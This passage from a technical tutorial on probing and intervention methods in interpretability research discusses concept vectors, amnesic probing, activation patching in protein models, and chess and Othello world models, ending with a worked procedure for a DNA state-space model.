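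Kutluozen and colleagues also note that their measures underrate curved encodings. Suppose a representation encodes only hue, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Reverse R² is only 0.30 if z is the angle θ, running from 0 to 2π, because a straight line fits the circle poorly. It is 1 if z is the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A low value can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong coordinates for z.

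Rare properties and those on weak directions also have a low reverse R². A feature that shifts the activations by a fixed amount in 1% of images adds about 25 times less variance than one that does so in half of them. Sparse autoencoders and transfer tests are better at finding such features. A low reverse R² shows that a property does not dominate the representation, but the property can still have a large effect on the output if later layers give it large weights.

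## Does the network use what the probe finds?

A high probe score is evidence that a network's activations correlate with a property, but it does not show that later layers use that property. Suppose a layer has three activations, x, y and z, and the network outputs 2x + y. A probe could perfectly decode a property from z, yet setting z to 0 on every input would not change the output. Convolutional networks with a texture bias are a milder case. Probes easily decode shape from their activations, but their outputs depend mostly on texture.

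To test whether the network uses what the probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. They can shift the activations along the probe's direction, remove the activations' component along that direction, or replace some activations with those from another input.

### Nudging activations towards a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how sensitive an image network's output is to a concept such as "striped". They collected photographs of striped things and random photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Shamail and McWhite located protein motifs with such vectors, but did not test their effect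 on the output. Kim and colleagues calculated how the score of a class changes when the activations f(x) of an image x move a tiny step ε along v:

S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the class's score before the softmax. In the example above, the gradient ∇h is (2, 1, 0), so a vector along z has a sensitivity of 0. The concept's overall score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

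Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, and a meaningless vector can get an extreme score. If h is a weighted sum of the activations, for example, the gradient is the same for every image, so almost every vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random photographs. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5.

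In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, stripes were the most important of the tested textures for the class "zebra". Dots also scored highly at one layer, but that result failed the significance test. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which revealed a bias.

Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks whose behaviour they could establish independently. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions, which should lower a network's accuracy only if it relied on them. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture but sometimes relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept scores closely matched this pattern.

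The overall score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one with a large effect. The vector v can also partly represent something that merely accompanies the concept. If most of the striped examples were fabrics, v would partly represent fabric.

### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted properties from BERT, a language network trained to fill in hidden words. To delete a single direction w from a representation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

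h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

The product w · h′ is then 0, so a probe with weights w gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new linear probe on h′, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting many directions could damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, in percent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

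| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
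| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe reads phrase boundaries well, but deleting them does not hurt performance, as with z in the opening example. Deleting the 12 part-of-speech types, however, lowers performance by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowers it by only about 4. The evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT also uses grammatical relations. Deleting those relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

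In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy before deletion was 57.7%. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. These drops were slightly larger than those from the random deletions, which left accuracy at 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT thus seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it infers a word from context. A property that is irrelevant in one task may matter in another, so researchers should test the behaviour they want to explain.

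Deleting a property can also remove information correlated with it. Suppose a network needs a signal u, which is 1 or −1, and does not represent a property p that happens to equal u on 90% of inputs. A probe for p will find the direction of u and be right 90% of the time. Deleting that direction ruins the output, so the network appears to have used p. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the true value of the property as an extra input and retraining the part after the deletion. In the example, accuracy would recover only to 90%, because p cannot replace u on the other inputs. BERT's accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which shows that deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

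The method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had largely rebuilt the property from what remained. If an early deletion leaves the output unchanged, researchers should probe the later layers before concluding that the network does not use the property. Both risks apply to the experiment by Li, Salehi and colleagues that removed the same-object signal from DINOv2.

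### Moving an object in a generated image

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) predicted in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that if an image generator uses its representation of where an object is, editing that representation should move the object. They studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth labels, and generated each image in 15 denoising steps.

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on an image generator's attention layers using 246 generated images and tested them on 371 others. Two other networks supplied the labels, one for the foreground object and one for depth. They scored the foreground probe by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the sum of their areas. At the last generation step it averaged 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a generator with random weights. The depth probe's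 error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the generator with random weights. Probes could outline the object as early as the second step, when the image still looked like noise.

For each edit, the researchers shifted the foreground region by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, in an image 512 pixels wide. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe predicted the shifted region, then let the generator continue. They made these adjustments during the first five steps, with the same text prompt and starting noise as before. The table gives median results for five edits of each test image.

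| Property edited | Measure | Original image | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground region | Overlap with the target (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth map | Difference from the target (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues did not compare these edits with random changes of the same size, but random changes would be unlikely to move an object to a position chosen in advance. The results are therefore good evidence that the generator uses something in the edited activations. They are weaker evidence that it uses depth or foreground specifically, because gradient descent can also change correlated properties. The networks that supplied the training labels also judged the edited images, so any systematic errors they make would affect both the labels and the evaluation.

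Edits at later steps could not move the object, even though the probes were most accurate at those steps. By then the partly denoised image presumably fixes the object's position, and the activations only reflect it. The same property can therefore affect the output at one stage and only be decodable at another.

### Tracing a contact through ESM-2

Zhang and colleagues discovered that ESM-2's predicted contacts return suddenly when a few more residues become visible. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, to find out why.

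They chose two proteins that show the effect in the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2. Their recovery score m is the total contact probability that ESM-2 predicts between two segments, divided by the total it predicts from the complete sequence. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raised m from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme, revealing four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. Each protein thus provides two nearly identical inputs with very different recovery scores.

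Nainani and colleagues divided the activations into sparse autoencoder features at eight layers. Counting each feature separately at every position gives about 13 million candidates. The effect of a candidate a is

effect(a) = m(successful run with a taken from the failing run) − m(successful run)

A strongly negative value means the successful run depends on a. Since running ESM-2 millions of times was impractical, the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and then tested the top candidates together. Keeping 2,401 candidates for MetXA (0.022%) or 1,801 for TOP2 (0.015%) preserved 70% of the recovery score when everything else was set to its value in the failing run.

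These percentages understate how much of ESM-2 takes part in predicting a contact. The two inputs differ by only a few residues, and swapping a feature that has the same value in both runs has no effect. The experiment therefore identifies the features that make the difference between failure and success, but not those that both runs need.

Many of the important features in layer 4 detect short motifs. One fires two positions before an isoleucine, and it switched on in MetXA when the isoleucine became visible. In layers 8 to 16, many of the important features respond to whole protein domains. To test whether the motif detectors control the domain detectors, Nainani and colleagues used two runs for each pair:

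1. In a successful run, set the motif detector to its value from the failing run and record how the domain detector changes.
2. In a new successful run, set only the domain detector to the recorded value and measure the change in m.

The second run isolates the part of the motif detector's effect that passes through that domain detector. In MetXA, detectors for four motifs acted through a layer-12 feature for the enzyme's domain. This suggests that ESM-2 identifies the domain from a few local cues and then predicts contacts typical of it. Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility when they argued that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs.

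Much of the mechanism remains unexplained. Nainani and colleagues could interpret only eight of the 50 candidate features needed in layer 12 for MetXA. Those eight accounted for 38% of the recovery that the layer's features had to explain. Features for domains that MetXA does not have mattered more than features for its own domain (29% against 8%). Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 checks related folds, but the labels may also be narrower than what these features detect.

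### Circuits in ProtoMech

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, but not how the network computes the next. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, built ProtoMech to approximate that computation in the 8-million-weight ESM-2. It replaces the output of each feedforward network with a sum over sparse features from the same layer and all earlier ones:

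ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ + bₗ

Here aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, most of which are zero. Dₖₗ converts these activations into a contribution to layer l, and bₗ is a constant.

Tsui and colleagues trained probes on ESM-2's last feedforward output to recognise protein families and to predict the measured function of mutants. They then ranked ProtoMech's features by their estimated contribution to the probe's prediction and added them in small batches. They stopped when the probe regained at least 70% of its original performance or did as well as it did with all the features. The baseline uses transcoders that draw on only one layer's features at a time.

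| Input to the probe | Protein family (F1) | Mutant function (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| All ProtoMech features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Selected ProtoMech features | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Selected single-layer features | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Tsui and colleagues call the sets of ProtoMech features they select circuits. The circuits for protein families contain 150 features on average (0.8% of the total) and retain 79% of ESM-2's performance. Those for protein function contain 167 on average (0.9%) and retain 74%. The retained percentages partly reflect the decision to stop selecting features at 70%.

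The small circuits also relied on ESM-2's original attention outputs, because ProtoMech replaced only the feedforward networks. When Tsui and colleagues reconstructed attention as well, errors accumulated from layer to layer and performance dropped substantially. In addition, the circuits were tested on a probe's predictions, so they show which features a family probe needs. ESM-2 may not need the same features to predict amino acids.

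Tsui and colleagues steered ESM-2 by fixing selected ProtoMech features at high values, then chose the mutations to which ESM-2 assigned the highest probability. For the protein domain GB1, the resulting variants had a mean predicted fitness of 1.67, compared with −2.76 for random mutations and 0.70 for steering along the difference between the average activations of fit and unfit variants. The features therefore affect the amino acids ESM-2 predicts, but another network estimated the variants' fitness, and nobody measured it in a laboratory. Single-layer features had a higher mean for GB1 (1.97), although ProtoMech did better in 71% of the comparisons between the two across seven datasets.

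### Inside ESMFold's folding trunk

ESMFold passes ESM-2's residue vectors through a folding trunk of 48 blocks before predicting a structure. The trunk, which was trained on protein structures, keeps a vector for each residue and each pair of residues. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined what the trunk adds to ESM-2 and whether its features affect one another.

One study trained probes on ESM-2's last layer, with and without sparse features from the trunk. Adding the trunk features raised the AUC for contacts from 0.636 to 0.954, but the AUC for whether a residue is buried inside the protein stayed at 0.827. Adding features shuffled between examples changed the AUC by at most 0.010. The gain for contacts probably overstates how much the trunk has to compute, because the ESM-2 probe received only residue vectors, and contacts are much easier to read from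 ESM-2's attention than from those vectors.

Liu and colleagues then used gradients to estimate which features influence which features in later blocks. They tested these links by deleting the earlier feature during an ESMFold run and measuring the change in the later one. The table compares this change with the changes caused by two kinds of control edit.

| Features | Effect relative to an edit of the same size | Effect relative to an edit of the same size and alignment | Cases above the stricter control |
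|---|---|---|---|
| Single residues | 56.6 times | 1.42 times | 62% |
| Residue pairs | 31.7 times | 1.64 times | 88% |

The gap between the controls shows that a weak control can mislead. In the trunk's 1,024-dimensional residue space, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with the direction that the later feature responds to. A random edit therefore barely affects that feature, and almost any edit aligned with that direction seems to have a large effect by comparison. The stricter control is as closely aligned as the real deletion, so the 1.42-fold effect is the better estimate of how much the specific feature matters. That effect is small, and the real deletion had less effect than the control in more than a third of cases.

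*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from intervening on whole segments. In about 10,000 experiments, the researchers replaced the activations for a helical segment with those for a hairpin (two strands joined by a tight turn), or the reverse. Replacing both the residue vectors and the pair vectors throughout ESMFold's trunk produced the new shape in about 40% of cases. In those cases, replacing the residue vectors in a single block worked best at the start of the trunk and rarely after the first eight blocks, while replacing the pair vectors worked from about block 25. The structure predictors OpenFold and Boltz-1 showed the same two stages.

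The same study tested directions of the kind that probes find. Lu and colleagues computed a charge direction by subtracting the average vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. Shifting the vectors of two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges turned some of them into hairpins in all three predictors. Shifting both strands of a real hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold. Random damage should not produce attraction in one case and repulsion in the other, so this is strong evidence that the trunk uses charge.

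### What interventions leave open

An intervention can create activations that never occur naturally. If a direction normally takes the values 4 and 6, deleting it sets the value to 0, and the output may change only because later layers have never received such an input. Replacing the value with the average, 5, would keep it closer to normal. Lu and colleagues shifted charge by three standard deviations, which may also have taken it outside the normal range. Copying real activations does not completely solve the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of another.

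Deleting a feature the network uses may not change the output, because another feature can compensate. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, a and b, and both carry the same signal. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both removes the signal. This may be why deleting any single feature in Liu and colleagues' study left the predicted fold much the same. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) examines how a protein model predicts the first residue of a chain. It uses the opposite test, setting every component to zero except a proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. This test can detect a circuit that has a backup, but it moves the activations even further from those the model normally produces.

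Patching results also depend on which inputs are compared. In the ESM-2 experiment, a different failing input might have highlighted different features. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites evidence that patching results can also vary substantially with the method and the measure of behaviour, and recommends treating them as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up.

The evidence for protein language models also comes from few cases. Nainani and colleagues traced contacts in two proteins, both selected because their contacts return suddenly as more residues become visible, and ProtoMech covers only the smallest ESM-2 model. Zhang and colleagues found other contacts that return gradually. Tracing some of those would show whether ESM-2 also recognises a domain first in such cases.

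## What carries over to other architectures?

A probe needs only activations and labels, so researchers can train one on almost any network. The linear probe has changed little across architectures, but researchers have had to rethink what to use as labels, where to read the activations and what to compare the scores with.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network, a stack of 20 convolutional blocks, outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed only the network.

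McGrath and colleagues used computer programs to label the positions. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote code for 116 others, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. They fitted a linear probe for each concept at every block and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. As in Rao and colleagues' contact regression, a penalty kept most of the probe weights at zero.

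This grid of probes includes two baselines, since depth 0 is the raw input and training step 0 is the untrained network. Many concepts scored low on both. Their scores often stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose with depth over roughly the first ten blocks, then levelled off. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. The gains must therefore come from what the network learned.

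The later blocks may compute concepts that nobody thought to label. A follow-up study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searches for concept directions without human labels and reports teaching some of the concepts to four grandmasters.

In all 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score most overestimated White's position, Black's queen could be captured. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such exchanges because its search may stop halfway through one, whereas Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges. A probe's predictions can differ from its labels because the network computes something slightly different from the program that produced the labels.

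McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's expected result from the concepts. The weights for the pieces approached the values taught to beginners after about 128,000 training steps. Stockfish's "imbalance" concept got a weight near zero, and probes could read it from early blocks but not from the last block. This suggests that the network does not use imbalance to evaluate positions, but the evidence is only correlational.

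### When the labels make a linear probe fail

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

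A linear probe was right at most 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised a linear probe's accuracy on the same network from 75.0% to 99.6% by changing only the labels. The new labels described each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

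The table shows why the labels matter so much.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

To get the colour from the owner, a probe has to combine the owner with whose turn it is. This is the "exactly one of two" problem from the first section, which a nonlinear probe can solve but a linear probe can't. The linear probes' scores are consistent with this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

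The random-weights baseline that Nanda and colleagues report is less useful. It scored at most 37%, well below the 61.8% achieved by always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game, so the probe was probably badly fitted. Their interventions provide better evidence. When they added the probe's directions to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted set of legal moves for the altered board had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues got 0.12 by adjusting the activations with gradient descent. Both teams had to edit several layers, because later layers otherwise receive information from the unedited ones.

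However, the network doesn't always need the whole board to compute the legal moves. Late in the game, it often computed them at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read every square.

Results from other networks support the finding about labels. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe with relative labels succeeded even on a one-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. McGrath and colleagues had avoided the labeling problem in chess by defining many of their concepts relative to the player to move.

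### AlphaFold2 and protein language models

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure. Its main component, the Evoformer, keeps one vector for each residue and one for each pair of residues. Chauhan (2026), in *When Does Structure Help?*, tested whether linear probes do better on these vectors than on ESM-2's. To get one pair vector per residue, Chauhan used the vector that pairs each residue with itself.

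| Property | Score | ESM-2 | AlphaFold2, residue vectors | AlphaFold2, pair diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of binding to a small molecule | Correlation | 0.449 | 0.307 | 0.278 |
| Flexibility of a residue | Correlation | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.436 |
| More flexible than the protein's median | AUC | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Allosteric site | AUC | 0.485 | 0.548 | 0.497 |

At an allosteric site, binding changes the protein's activity somewhere else. Chauhan concludes that AlphaFold2 helps predict allostery because allostery depends on the protein's folded shape. The evidence is weak, because the data cover only 47 proteins and the score of 0.548 is barely better than guessing. ESM-2's advantage in predicting binding strength is clearer. It probably reflects general properties of protein families, because the probe received no information about the molecule that binds.

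The set-up also put AlphaFold2 at a disadvantage. It received a single sequence instead of its usual alignment of related proteins, and the diagonal leaves out the vectors that link two different residues, which are the obvious place to look for distances. The results therefore show only what these vectors add to ESM-2, and AlphaFold2 may well encode more.

The result most likely to carry over is that the way the data is split can change which representation scores best. When residues from the same protein could appear in both the training and test sets, ESM-2 seemed to predict flexibility better than AlphaFold2's pair diagonal (0.672 against about 0.600). When each protein was kept in one set, ESM-2's score fell to 0.407, below the pair diagonal's 0.436. Related proteins could still appear in both sets, and Chauhan argues that any leakage from this affects all representations equally. But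 sharing proteins between the sets inflated ESM-2's score more than AlphaFold2's, so sharing related proteins might too.

### DNA language models

DNA language models learn to predict parts of a DNA sequence, which has only four letters. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) compared probes on frozen DNA models with versions of the same models trained further on each task. The table shows the probe's score as a percentage of the further-trained model's score. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts, and splice sites mark where the cell cuts the copy.

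| Model | Promoters (%) | Splice sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 98 | 60 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 95 | 80 |
| GENERATOR-v2 | 100 | 88 |
| Omni-DNA | 98 | 72 |

Datta and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in the signals. Promoters differ from other DNA in overall composition, which averaging preserves, while a splice site depends on a few letters at an exact place. The researchers tried other ways of combining the vectors, such as taking the maximum or keeping only the largest vectors, and the gap remained. But none of these methods reads the vector at the possible splice site on its own, so the information may still be easy to read there.

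The percentages also don't show how well a probe could do without the network. On a two-class task with equally common classes, guessing scores about 0.5, which is 52% of a further-trained network's score of 0.96. HyenaDNA's 50% on one type of splice site may therefore mean that the probe did no better than guessing. A probe trained only on letter frequencies might also achieve much of the promoter score. *DART-Eval* (2024) makes a stricter comparison between a convolutional probe on the frozen model and a similar convolutional network trained directly on the DNA sequence.

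Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines both kinds of comparison. The floor is the best score that chosen simple inputs allow, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe covers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed for the total weight the studies should receive. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, the probe's position between floor and ceiling, was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the drop came from the data, not from a worse representation. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies of language models, including one on Othello, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held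 up, but the text largely explained others.

### Where a vision-language model loses information

A vision-language model passes an image through an image encoder, converts the result with a small projection network and feeds it to a language model, which writes an answer. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues placed linear probes after each part and compared the probes' results with the written answers. The table shows their results, in percent, for the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023.

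| Task | Guessing | Image encoder | Projection | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting up to four objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position of two objects | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The encoder clearly separates dog breeds, but the language model fails to use this information in its answers. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that joined the two parts, since only 0.17% of its examples concerned dog breeds. When they shuffled the labels as a control, probes on a related model scored close to chance on most tasks.

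For relative position, scores rise from the image encoder to the language model's answers, which were right 63% of the time. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, and a similar language model was right just 25.6% of the time without an image. The encoder's output must therefore allow at least 63% accuracy, which contradicts Chandhok and colleagues' claim that the encoder loses the information. The probe probably missed the information because it received an average over the image, whereas the language model received the vectors separately and could compare where the two objects were.

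### A procedure for an unfamiliar network

These cases and the earlier ones suggest the following order of work:

1. Define the property precisely and write down several ways to code it, because a linear probe may fail on one coding and succeed on another.
2. List all the places where activations can be read, because architectures differ in where they keep information.
3. Decide how to combine vectors from different positions, because averaging removes order and dilutes local signals.
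4. Choose a linear probe, a small nonlinear probe and the baselines, because a score has no meaning without them.
5. Split the data by source, such as protein family or video, because a probe may otherwise just recognise the source.
6. Select the layer and place on validation data, because the best of many test scores is partly luck.
7. Test the probe on a different kind of data, because it may rely on cues peculiar to the first kind.
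8. Intervene on the activations, because the network may not use what the probe finds.

Consider how this would work for a state-space model of DNA. Such a model has no attention. It reads the sequence one letter at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, the state:

sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, yₜ = Csₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at position t, sₜ is the state, and yₜ is the output. In many recent versions, the matrices also depend on the input.

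To test whether a model represents donor sites, where a coding stretch (exon) ends and a non-coding one (intron) begins, a probe could label each position by whether an intron starts after it, or by whether it lies in an exon or an intron. A gene can lie on either of DNA's two strands, one of which runs against the model's reading direction. The labels should therefore record direction relative to the model's reading direction, like "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

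Researchers can probe the state, the layer's output and the residual stream. With 256 channels and 16 state numbers per channel, the state has 4,096 numbers, while the residual stream has only 256. Each probe therefore needs an untrained baseline of the same size, and reverse predictivity can help show whether a high score on the state reflects more than its size.

Averaging over the sequence would make little sense for a property of one position. Introns almost always start with the letters GT, which a left-to-right model has not yet read at position t, so the probe should read the activations a few letters later, say at t + 6. The negative examples should also contain GT, or the probe could succeed just by recognising those two letters.

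The main baseline is a probe on the one-hot encoding of the surrounding letters, up to the same position t + 6. For a control task, the researcher can assign a random label to each of the 4,096 possible six-letter strings. The score of a convolutional network trained on the full sequence up to t + 6 is an estimate of the ceiling. If the baseline scores 0.80, the ceiling is 0.95 and the probe scores 0.86, the probe closes 40% of the gap between baseline and ceiling.

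Each chromosome should go entirely into the training, validation or test set, with related genes in the same set. If the model was pretrained on the entire human genome, it has already processed the test chromosomes, so it is also worth testing on a species outside the pretraining data. Eight layers, three places and three reading positions give 72 combinations. The researcher uses the validation chromosomes to pick one, runs the same search for the untrained model, and then scores only the chosen combination on the test set.

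A few introns start with GC instead of GT, so they are a good test of transfer. A probe that recognises only the typical letters would do badly on them, while one that detects a general donor-site signal should still work. The floor and ceiling need to be measured again on these sites, since both can change.

To intervene, the researcher removes the probe's direction at real donor sites and adds it at other GTs. Exons follow a three-letter rhythm that introns lack, so the model's next predictions can show which of the two it expects. If the model uses the direction, removing it should make those predictions look more like exon, and adding it should make them look more like intron. Random edits of the same size serve as the control. If editing one layer has no effect, the researcher should try editing several, as in Othello.

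### What not to assume

The way probe accuracy changes with depth differs too much between models to carry over. For many chess concepts, accuracy levelled off about halfway through AlphaZero's layers, while in Othello-GPT the board state relative to the current player became easier to read until almost the last layer. Even among protein language models, the best layer to probe depends on the task.

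State-space models compute no attention weights, so the method of reading protein contacts from attention heads does not carry over to them. The method also failed on the ProGen2 models, which are left-to-right transformers. The categorical Jacobian does not use attention weights, but in a left-to-right model, changing an amino acid can affect only later predictions. Averaging the effects in both directions, as Zhang and colleagues do for ESM-2, would therefore only halve the one effect that exists.

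The level of the untrained baseline is equally specific. Random weights gave low scores for many chess concepts but 73% for the Othello board.

Linear probes may also succeed partly because of the architecture. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers encode properties along fixed directions because their output layers and parts of their attention read activations linearly. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network answered about 95% of problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% accuracy. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. One small arithmetic task cannot establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to check how a network's later layers read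 its activations before treating a failed linear probe as evidence that a property is missing.
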